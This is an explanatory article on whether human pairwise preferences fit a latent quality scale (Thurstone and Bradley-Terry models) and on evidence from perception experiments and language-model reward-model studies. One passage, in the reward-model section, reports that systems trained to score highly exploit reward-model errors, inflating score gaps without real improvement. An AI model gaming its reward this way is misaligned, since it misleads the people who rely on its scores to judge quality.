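# Whether human pairwise preferences fit a latent quality scale, and how quality gaps map to preference rates

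## What does it mean for choices to follow a latent quality scale?

Pairwise comparison measures quality by having people see two items at a time and pick the better one. Psychologists used it in the 1920s to grade handwriting, food scientists in the 1950s to compare roast pork, and developers of large language models now use it to compare written responses. To turn the choices into measurements, analysts usually assume a latent quality scale, on which each item has a single number that nobody observes directly. These numbers should explain all the choices between items. Chatbot leaderboards rank language models on such a scale. Many reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score responses to a given prompt, rest on the same assumption.

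People's choices don't always follow a latent quality scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Even when people rank the items consistently, they may prefer one item to another at rates that no scale could produce.

### From a single judgement to a preference rate

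Suppose an annotator reads a prompt, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue, then reads responses A and B and picks A. This adds one row to the data set, with the prompt, the two responses and the choice. In the plain form of the method, the row doesn't include how much better A seemed or how long the annotator hesitated.

A preference rate is the share of judgements of a pair that favour a particular item. If 70 of 100 judgements favour A, the preference rate for A over B is 70%, and the rate for B over A is 30%. Those judgements could come from one person who judged the pair 100 times, or from 100 people who judged it once each. One person's rate measures how steady their judgement is, but a rate of 70% across 100 people could arise either because they all waver or because 70 would always pick A and 30 would always pick B.

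Ralph Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) illustrates the difference with an experiment from his 1952 paper with Milton Terry, in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge and seven of ten with the second. Pooled over both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near indifference. Bradley's analysis found no clear difference between the diets in the pooled data, but it did find marked disagreement between the judges.

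### The Thurstone model and the Bradley-Terry model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first of the two standard models in 1927. In the Thurstone model, each item has a score, and each time a person looks at the item, the quality they perceive is drawn from a normal distribution centered on that score. The person chooses whichever item seems better at that moment. The item with the lower score can therefore win, and it wins more often when the two scores are close.

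Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out five versions of the model, and the simplest, Case V, is the one in common use. It assumes that perceived quality varies by the same amount for every item, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the variation in one item is independent of the variation in the other. The difference between two such quantities has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the preference rate is

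$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A rate of 70% corresponds to 0.524 on the horizontal axis of that curve, so A's score exceeds B's by 0.524 × 1.414, or 0.74 of a standard deviation.

Thurstone had a single observer in mind, and he spaced the scale so that the observer's variation was normal by definition. When a group of people each judge a pair once, normality becomes an assumption about how opinions vary across the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features of the items did not split the group.

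Thurstone soon tested the model on a group he had good reason to think was split. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he had 239 Chicago undergraduates mark which nationality they would rather associate with in each of the 210 possible pairs of 21 nationalities. He computed 21 scores from the answers and used them to recalculate the 210 preference rates. The recalculated rates missed the observed ones by 3 percentage points on average. When the same students judged the same pair twice, the two rates differed by about 2 points, so most of the misfit was no larger than the students' own inconsistency. Thurstone tested the scores on the same rates he had used to fit them, which makes the fit look better than it would on new data, though 20 free numbers (one score is fixed by convention) are unlikely to fit 210 rates by accident. The worst misfit, 6 points on average,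 was in the comparisons involving Jews. Jewish students made up 15% of the group and prejudice against them was common among the rest, and Thurstone suspected that attitudes here might form two clusters instead of one bell curve.

Bradley and Terry proposed their model in 1952. It had a forerunner: the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and

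$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}.$$

An item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times in three. Most current work takes the logarithm of the strength as the score, $s = \log \pi$. The model then has a simple form in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the preference rate divided by one minus the preference rate:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ over } B)} = s_A - s_B .$$

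If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. The log of those odds, 0.85, is the gap between A and B on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The link function is the curve that turns a quality gap into a preference rate. Thurstone's is the cumulative normal curve, and Bradley and Terry's is the logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. Both are S-shaped, passing through 50% at a gap of zero and flattening towards 0% and 100%. If a gap produces a 70% rate, doubling it gives 84.5% under the Bradley-Terry model and 85.3% under the Thurstone model. Quadrupling it gives 96.7% and 98.2%, so the curves differ mainly where one item almost always wins. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. Bradley reached the same conclusion and preferred the logistic form because more extensions of it existed.

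If perceived quality varies according to a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a skewed bell curve, the difference in perceived quality between two items follows the logistic curve exactly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies this to people who annotate responses. It assumes that each annotator consistently judges a response by its score plus a personal bias, so the only randomness is in which annotator sees the pair. The paper adds that placing the randomness in the comparison itself can give the same formula. A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is therefore compatible with both inconsistent annotators and consistent ones who disagree with each other.

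### The zero and the unit of the scale

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any predicted rate, so the scale has no natural zero. Analysts choose one by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero. This means no point on the scale marks where a response becomes good. A set of excellent responses and a set of poor ones can receive identical scores if the preference rates within one set match those within the other.

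The amount of noise in the choices sets the scale's unit. Thurstone used the standard deviation of perceived quality as his unit, and the logistic curve has a fixed spread. Suppose one group of annotators favours A over B 70% of the time, and a second group, reading more carefully, does so 90% of the time. The gap in log-odds grows from 0.85 to 2.20, although the responses are the same. Thurstone applied this idea in the nationality study, where his scores spanned nearly six units. He reasoned that a group whose scores spanned only three would be more tolerant, because its members' preferences would be weaker or less uniform. A wide gap between two fitted scores can therefore reflect a large difference in quality or close agreement among the judges, and the choices alone do not distinguish the two.

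### What a third item adds

A latent quality scale can be tested only with three or more items. With two items, some gap will reproduce any preference rate between 0% and 100%. Three items give three preference rates, one per pair, but only two free gaps, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In general, $n$ items give $n(n-1)/2$ rates but only $n-1$ free gaps.

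Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Four conditions, each stronger than the last, specify how often they should choose A over C. The first three are forms of stochastic transitivity, and they apply when annotators choose A over B, and B over C, at least half the time.

| Condition | Required rate for A over C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half | at least 50% |
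| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the other two rates | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the other two rates | at least 70% |
| Product rule | odds equal to the product of the other two odds | 77.8% |

Data that satisfy one of these conditions also satisfy those above it in the table. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) places the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models in a wider family, in which each item has a score and a link function converts the gap between two scores into a preference rate. Every model in that family satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C. Because the link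 function never decreases, the preference rate for A over C is at least as high as the rate for A over B or B over C.

If annotators chose A over C 45% of the time, the majority choices would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and no ranking would be possible. At 55%, the ranking A, B, C survives, but moderate stochastic transitivity fails. At 65%, the moderate condition holds but the strong one fails, which rules out a single scale under every link function of this kind. At 72%, the strong condition holds, and some link function could fit the three rates, but the logistic curve could not. A consistent ranking is therefore a much weaker claim than a single scale, and a scale with an unknown link function is a weaker claim than the Bradley-Terry model. Rates counted from a limited number of judgements also vary by chance, so any test of these conditions has to allow for sampling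 error.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C are the product of the odds of A over B, 7 to 3, and the odds of B over C, 3 to 2. That makes 3.5 to 1, or a rate of 77.8%. In log-odds the same calculation is a sum, with 0.85 and 0.41 adding to about 1.25. The Thurstone model instead adds positions on the normal curve. The 70% rate is at 0.524 and the 60% rate at 0.253, and their sum, about 0.778, corresponds to a rate of 78.2%. The two predictions differ by less than half a percentage point, so it would take tens of thousands of judgements between A and C to tell them apart.

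The product rule and the Bradley-Terry model are equivalent. Any item, say C, can serve as a reference, with every other item's score defined as the log-odds of choosing it over C. Under the product rule, the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. The log-odds of A over B therefore equal A's score minus B's score, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues trace this derivation of the model to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good.

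Hamilton and colleagues also retell an argument for the rule that Thomas Jech published in 1983. In it, nobody can compare A with C directly, so one annotator compares A with B and another compares B with C. A counts as the winner over C only if A beats B and B beats C. C counts as the winner only if both results go the other way, and any other combination is inconclusive. In the example, A wins with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and C with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the odds are again 3.5 to 1. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which they call a little bold. The argument shows what one could consistently infer from the indirect comparisons, but it gives no reason why annotators who see A and C side by side should choose at that rate.

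Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, single votes would sometimes form cycles. If three annotators each judge one of the three pairs, the chance that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.222, or 9.3%. The opposite cycle also has a 9.3% chance, so nearly one in five sets of three votes would form a cycle in this example. The product rule is equivalent to requiring that the two cycles be equally likely for every three items.

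### How analysts fit the scores

Analysts start from the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that annotators chose item $i$ over item $j$, and if the judgements are independent, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \,\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} .$$

Each choice adds the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it to the log-likelihood. When the log-likelihood is at its maximum, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes the classic way to find the maximum, which goes back to Zermelo. The algorithm starts with arbitrary strengths. It then replaces each item's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where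 each opponent contributes the number of comparisons between the two items divided by the sum of their current strengths. It rescales the strengths and repeats until they settle.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgements in all. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They predict that the first version would beat the second in about 24 of their 140 comparisons, and it won 28. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the strengths also predict how often the third would be preferred, 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or 62% of the time. Much of a scale's practical value comes from predictions like this, which depend entirely on the product rule.

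The procedure returns scores whether or not a scale exists. Suppose that annotators judge each of the three pairs in the running example 100 times and favour A over C in 65 cases. No scale can combine that rate with 70% for A over B and 60% for B over C. Maximum likelihood still produces three scores, which imply rates of 65.2% for A over B, 55.2% for B over C and 69.8% for A over C. Each is just under 5 points from the observed rate. An analyst can't detect this misfit from the scores alone and has to compare the predicted rates with the observed ones.

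Sometimes the maximum does not exist. If A wins every comparison, raising A's score always makes the data more probable, so A's score has no finite estimate. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that analysts can also get a finite solution by penalizing extreme scores.

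The basic formula does not account for ties or lapses. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension handles ties by assuming that a judge declares one whenever the perceived gap between the items falls below a threshold. Lapses are judgements made without regard to the two items, such as guesses. If a model has no term for lapses, they affect the scores it estimates.

### Leaderboard scores and reward-model scores

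On a chatbot leaderboard, the items being compared are the language models themselves. A visitor writes a prompt, two models respond, and the visitor votes for one of them. Each model gets a single score across all prompts. If model A beats model B 70% of the time, that rate is an average over all prompts and voters. The two models might split evenly on poetry while A wins 90% of the time on programming. Votes far outnumber the scores to be estimated. Sun and colleagues cite 2024 figures of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of this kind, which is an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

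A reward model scores single responses. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, its developers assume

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes in the prompt and a response and returns a score. Here the data are extremely thin. A typical response takes part in one comparison, so $N$ responses come with about $N/2$ judgements, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. The network gets round this by computing scores from features of the text, so that judgements of similar responses inform one another, and it can score responses that no annotator has seen. The preference rate for a particular pair is then something the network infers. With one judgement per pair, nobody has counted it.

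The lack of a fixed zero matters more for reward models. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores changes no predicted preference rate, so the choices provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Sun and colleagues favour collecting comparisons across prompts as well. They also point out that a developer who uses a reward model only to pick the best of several responses needs only the order of the scores to be right. The exact link function then doesn't matter, because any curve that keeps rising preserves the order.

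## Do preference rates rise smoothly as the quality gap widens?

In both standard models, the preference rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the quality gap widens. To test this, a researcher needs an independent gap, a difference in quality measured without using the choices it is supposed to explain. A fitted gap, the difference between two scores estimated from choices, is not enough, because the analyst had to assume a link function to estimate the scores. An instrument can measure a difference in weight or angle, but not how much better one explanation of the blue sky is than another. Researchers who study language-model output therefore use substitutes, most of which depend on human choices in some way.

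### The psychometric function

Psychologists have long measured how people's choices change with the size of a difference in weight, brightness or number. In a typical experiment, a participant lifts a 100-gram weight and a second weight, and reports which is heavier. The experimenter varies the second weight from, say, 90 to 110 grams and repeats each pairing many times. Plotting how often the participant picks the second weight against its difference from 100 grams gives a curve called the psychometric function. It starts near 0% for the lightest weights, passes through about 50% at 100 grams and approaches 100% for the heaviest. Experiments in which people compare the brightness of two patches of light, or the number of dots in two clouds shown too briefly to count, produce curves of the same general shape.

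Thurstone's model predicts this S shape, because momentary variation in perception often reverses a small difference but rarely a large one. The slope of the curve measures the participant's sensitivity, which psychologists often express as the gap at which the participant is right 75% of the time. A habit of favouring one option, such as the weight in the right hand, shifts the curve sideways, so that it crosses 50% at a gap other than zero.

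Real curves often stop short of 0% and 100%, because people sometimes press the wrong key or look away. If a participant lapses on a share $\lambda$ of trials and guesses evenly on those, the rate at a gap $\Delta$ is

$$P(\Delta) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,F(\Delta),$$

where $F$ is the curve for trials on which the participant pays attention. A lapse rate of 4% gives a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 98%. In log-odds, the ceiling is 3.9, and no gap, however wide, can push the participant past it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds would keep growing in proportion to the gap.

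Even when items can be measured in a physical unit, the difference in that unit may not determine the preference rate. People notice a 10-gram difference between weights of about 100 grams far more easily than between weights of about a kilogram, because sensitivity to weight depends roughly on the ratio of the two. The preference rate therefore follows different curves for light and heavy weights when plotted against the difference in grams, but the curves nearly coincide when plotted against the difference in the logarithm of the weight. So a preference rate can rise smoothly with the gap in every part of a range without being a function of the gap alone.

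### Xing's study of tilted bars

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses data from a perceptual experiment to examine what comparisons reveal when people have limited attention. Gabriela Tavares, Pietro Perona and Antonio Rangel published the experiment in 2017. Its 25 participants made 31,854 comparisons, or about 1,270 each. Each time, they saw two tilted bars and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3 steps. They also recorded how long participants took and where they looked.

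Across all participants, choices followed a logistic curve on which each step added 1.14 to the log-odds of picking the better bar. Individual participants' slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. The table converts these slopes into preference rates.

| | Slope | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive participant | 0.45 | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| All participants pooled | 1.14 | 76% | 91% | 97% |
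| Most sensitive participant | 2.70 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The preference rate never falls as the gap widens, and a logistic curve describes its rise well. The case study includes no comparison with the cumulative normal, which would look almost the same over this range. The pooled curve flattens at about three steps. The most sensitive participant's curve is nearly flat after one step, while the least sensitive participant's is still rising at the widest gap tested.

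Such a spread also affects the shape of pooled data. Suppose the least and the most sensitive participants each contribute half the judgements. Their combined rate is 77% at one step and 90% at three, or 1.23 and 2.16 in log-odds. A logistic curve that reached 1.23 at one step would reach 3.69 at three. Each participant's own curve is logistic, but the average of the two levels off much earlier. The full group of 25 is less extreme than this pair, so its pooled curve should be closer to logistic. Preference data sets usually mix many annotators, so a curve that flattens early could reflect only differences in sensitivity.

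Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. The slope $\beta$ covers attention, effort and eyesight, and $\eta$ is a default tendency that doesn't depend on the gap. Gaze behaved like part of $\eta$. With the gap held fixed, each extra second a participant spent looking at one bar instead of the other went with an increase of 0.91 (standard error 0.03) in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. The data are observational and don't establish that gaze causes the choice, since people may look longer at a bar because they're already leaning towards it.

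Response times carried more information than choices did about how much closer one bar was to the target than the other. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest. Xing measured the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, because the better bar was on the left as often as on the right, so participants chose the left bar about equally often at every gap size. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, which is hundreds of times more than the choice but still very little for one trial.

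Annotation platforms typically record how long people take, so Xing suggests that they release these times. The times are harder to use for text than for tilted bars. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that some annotators are faster than others and that complex tasks take everyone longer. A quick annotator may settle a near-tie in less time than a slow one needs for an obvious case. Their method therefore ranks comparisons by response time only within a group, such as the comparisons made by one annotator, and trains a reward model to give faster decisions wider score gaps. In their synthetic tests, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61% to 83% of the data. They generated the response times from assumed models of choice, so the tests show what could be gained if faster decisions reflect stronger preferences, but they don't measure how closely this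 holds for people reading text.

### When both options are bad

The bars varied in only one respect. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to judging text, because an option can fail in several ways. They showed annotators pairs of wireframes, skeleton models of buildings made of corner points and edges, superimposed on the correct model. Annotators picked the wireframe that matched it better or marked the two as equal. Eleven of the 18 annotators built such models for a living, and most annotators judged about 3,500 pairs.

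Some of the wireframes came from algorithms entered in a contest. The researchers made others by damaging the correct model to a low, medium or high degree. These levels rank the damaged wireframes by quality independently of the annotators' choices, but don't measure how far apart they are. When annotators compared low and high damage of the same type, they chose the less damaged wireframe 98.3% of the time. The next table shows how often each type and degree of damage won against all opponents.

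| Damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra edges added | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Corners and their edges removed | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Corners split and moved | 78% | 82% | 65% |
| Edges split and bent | 64% | 65% | 48% |

Low damage beats high damage in every row, but preference rises with damage in three of the eight single steps, by one point in two of them. It is therefore uncertain whether preference rates rise steadily over narrow quality gaps, though they do rise over the wide one. The degrees of damage also aren't comparable across types of damage, since a highly damaged model with extra edges won more often than a lightly damaged one with missing corners. Langerman and colleagues suggest that a modeller can spot and delete a wrong edge but often can't work out where a missing one should go.

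Preferences weakened at the bottom of the quality range, where annotators tended to treat all reconstructions below some threshold as equal, even when one was geometrically closer to the truth. By their account, a roughly correct wireframe saves a modeller work because they can trace over it or repair it. If the wireframe is completely wrong, the modeller has to start from scratch, so one such wireframe is no more useful than another. Annotators often ranked an empty reconstruction slightly above a totally wrong one.

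The threshold describes a tendency that some raters showed more than others. One cluster of raters paid more attention to edges and more often marked poor reconstructions as equal. The other paid more attention to corners and tried to rank them. Across all raters, the share of wins for the weaker contest entries still ranged from 22% to 39%, so some differences among them remained.

The threshold finding means that the preference rate depends on where the two options lie in the range of geometric accuracy as well as on how far apart they are, so no single curve can map the gap in accuracy to a preference rate. A latent quality scale could still fit, because a Bradley-Terry model can place all the useless wireframes close together. The scale would then measure usefulness to a modeller instead of geometric accuracy.

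Langerman and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model, and its predicted share of wins for each wireframe matched the observed share to within about one percentage point. This is weak evidence for the logistic curve, because a maximum-likelihood fit matches each item's total wins whether or not the curve is correct. In a separate factor analysis, one factor explained about 85% of the variance in how often each rater chose each type of wireframe, and the next factor explained 5%. This supports a shared ordering of the wireframes, but it doesn't test whether the preference rates for individual pairs follow the curve.

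### How strongly annotators say they prefer a response

For language-model output, the easiest substitute for an independent measure of the quality gap is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. The same person makes the choice and rates its strength at the same time, so the rating describes the gap as that person perceived it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that these ratings take extra effort to collect and that people may find it hard to judge how strong their own preferences are.

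A strength label accompanies one annotator's choice, so measuring how often someone else would choose the same way requires a second judge. *Llama 2* (2023) reports such a comparison, with a reward model as the second judge. Annotators compared two responses and labelled the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). Meta's developers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured the percentage in which a reward model scored the annotator's preferred response higher. The log-odds in the table are calculated from these percentages.

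| Annotator's label | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Log-odds | Safety model on safety pairs | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 94.3% | 2.81 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 76.3% | 1.17 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 65.7% | 0.65 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 55.3% | 0.21 |

Agreement rises with every step in stated strength of preference. We can't tell from these data whether the rise is logistic, because the labels have an order but no distances between them. If the log-odds were proportional to the quality gap, the gap for "significantly better" would be about twice the gap for "better" on helpfulness and 2.4 times on safety.

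In both columns, agreement with annotators keeps rising up to the strongest label, but the rate it reaches depends on the model. On helpfulness pairs labelled "significantly better", the safety model matched the annotators' choices only 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. The annotators and the responses were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the models. The helpfulness model's 19.3% disagreement rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often another person would have disagreed.

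Meta's developers also used the strength labels in training. An ordinary reward model learns by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. They replaced this with $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$, with a larger margin $m$ for stronger preferences. When an annotator had called the difference large, the model therefore needed a wider score gap to reach the same loss. They found that the margin improved accuracy, especially on pairs whose responses differed clearly. This training may partly explain the steepness of the columns, even though the test comparisons were new.

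### Separate ratings of each response

Annotators can instead rate each response on its own. The difference between two ratings is measured, at least nominally, in scale points, and it is set before anyone is asked to choose between the responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and preferences. Annotators first rated two responses to the same prompt on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness. They then chose which response was slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. The researchers asked for three to five annotators per task, kept the three most similar preferences, and rounded their average to a whole number.

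The average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A one-point rating difference accompanied 58.0% of slight preferences, and a difference of three or four points accompanied 93.4% of strong ones. These percentages describe the rating gaps found at each preference strength. Plotting preference rates against quality gaps would instead require the share of pairs at each rating gap in which annotators preferred the higher-rated response. The results are what one would expect if preference rates rose monotonically with the gap, but they don't establish the shape of the rise or show where it flattens.

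Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because the ratings were too coarse to capture small differences. Two responses can both deserve a three out of five while one is plainly a little better. In 7.4% of cases, annotators showed no overall preference even though the ratings differed by at least a point. Wang and colleagues attributed this to disagreement among annotators that cancelled out in the average.

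The rating gap isn't independent of the preferences, because the same people gave both, moments apart. Someone who has just rated one response a four and the other a two is likely to prefer the first just to be consistent. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each task and removed tasks on which even those were far apart. This raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation of 0.90 is based on averages formed after this selection, and it would presumably be lower for individual annotators.

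Two further details resemble the perceptual experiments. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This could indicate a shifted midpoint, but the separate ratings also favour the second response, which was rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and lower in 33.9%. Annotators may have favoured whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid when they were too bad for naming a winner to be useful, and the researchers excluded those judgements. If annotators of text have a quality threshold like the 3D modellers', this exclusion removes many of the pairs that would reveal it.

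### Agreement among other annotators

When many people judge the same pair, the share who agree might measure the quality gap. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used agreement this way in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their data were judgements that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected in 2020 on summaries of Reddit posts. Some pairs have 22 votes. One of these pairs split 11 to 11, and in another, all 22 votes went to the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the quality gap largely determines how much people agree.

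The 2020 study allows a rough check, because some of its comparisons should have been harder than others. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries were varied samples from a single trained model, and about 80% of the time when one was a sample from a weaker baseline and the other was written by a person. If two people choose independently and each picks the better summary with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair in a group has the same preference rate, 65% agreement corresponds to a rate of 77%, and 80% agreement to a rate of 89%. This suggests that the preference rate is higher for the easier comparisons, but two groups with no measured quality gap are not enough to determine the shape of the curve.

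Agreement can't stand in for the quality gap in a plot of preference rates. Agreement measures how far the preference rate is from 50%, so the plot would show the rate against itself and would be smooth and monotone for any data. Gooding and Mansoor don't plot such a curve. They use agreement to choose training data, and their results are only indirect evidence about the quality gap.

They trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each, using the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries from a separate data set. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.74 for the model trained on the spread, 0.51 for high agreement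 and 0.09 for low agreement. A model evidently learns little about what experts value from pairs that divide annotators. The quality gap in those pairs may be small, but the annotators may also have judged them carelessly or wanted different things. In the 2020 study, agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so low initial agreement doesn't always mean that the summaries are equally good.

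### Reward-model scores

Researchers most often measure the quality gap between two language-model outputs as the difference between their reward-model scores. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) has the earliest detailed plot of preference rates against this gap. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible responses at each turn. The researchers trained reward models on 65% of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They grouped the test pairs by score gap and plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. If the logistic curve is right, the rate should be 73% at a gap of one, 88% at two and 95% at three.

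For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the rate at which crowdworkers preferred the higher-scored response followed the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers agreed with them a little more often than the score gap implied. This is the clearest published case of preference rates for language-model responses rising smoothly and close to logistically. The data are crowdworkers' choices on pairs that the models hadn't seen in training.

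The scores aren't independent of the logistic curve, however. Training adjusted them so that the logistic function of the gap would predict crowdworkers' choices, and a neural network can stretch or squeeze its scores to fit that curve. A close match on new pairs shows that the network learned to predict choices well, but it doesn't establish the true shape of people's response to quality. The researchers also excluded every comparison in which the crowdworker reported the weakest available preference, so the curve describes choices that people felt at least moderately sure of, and near-ties are under-represented.

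The match was weaker at the top of the scale, where Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less calibrated and less robust. A model trained on all the data was right on 74% of test comparisons between responses from their earliest system, 70% when a reward model had pre-selected the responses, and 67% when the responses came from systems trained to score highly. Part of this drop is expected, because good responses tend to have similar scores and narrow gaps are harder to call. But crowdworkers' preferences between successive versions of a trained system also didn't match the rates predicted from the scores. In another test, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained systems to score highly on one of the two models. The two models' scores agreed at first, but as training went on, the other model gave lower scores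 than the one used for training. A wide score gap near the top of the scale can thus come from the system exploiting the reward model's errors, with little real improvement in the responses.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 treat raw score gaps with more caution. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used open reward models to estimate preference probabilities for existing data sets, but first corrected the estimates in case they were overconfident. The correction groups pairs by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the preference rate observed in its group. Because it doesn't assume a logistic shape, it can correct a curve that flattens too early or too late.

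Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, came closer to measuring a preference rate for each pair. They sorted 512 pairs from Anthropic's data by score gap and divided them into five groups of about 102. GPT-4 judged each pair 12 times. In the group with the narrowest gaps, the 12 votes were unanimous in fewer than 40% of pairs and split between 6–6 and 9–3 in nearly 40%. GPT-4's choices matched the original human label less than half the time. In the group with the widest gaps, the votes were unanimous in more than 50% of pairs, and GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time.

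The trend is upward across the groups, but GPT-4 was far from unanimous on the pairs with the widest gaps, which would be surprising if the gap alone determined how consistent the votes are. The study doesn't test the logistic curve, and its repeated votes came from a language model, so it can't settle the question for people. Lin and colleagues had also trained their reward model on the same pairs they sorted. The model may have given some pairs a wide gap because it had learned their labels, which would raise the match with human labels in the top group.

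Newer calibration studies often use benchmarks in which each prompt comes with one response marked as correct or better. *WildReward* (2026) reports that its reward model's accuracy on such a benchmark rose as the researchers raised the minimum score gap for including a pair. To turn gaps into probabilities, they fitted a logistic curve with an adjustable slope and midpoint, so they assumed the logistic shape instead of testing it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared published reward models on a task with four responses per prompt. It measured the average difference between how confident a model was in its first choice and how often that choice was right. Models with smaller differences tended to be more accurate. Both studies measure how often a model picks the response marked in the benchmark. Neither measures the percentage of people who would reject that response, which could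 be, for example, 40%.

Reward scores can also be wrong in ways that don't average out. *CHARM* (2025) compared responses from 24 language models, using a reward model to pick the winners. For some language models, the win rates differed from those implied by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The reward model overvalued certain models' responses, perhaps because it had learned to favour their style. Adjusting its scores with the Arena ratings brought the two sets of win rates closer together, even for models not used in the adjustment. When a reward model overvalues one model's responses, pairs that include them are plotted at the wrong quality gap, so the average preference rate at a given gap depends on which models wrote the responses.

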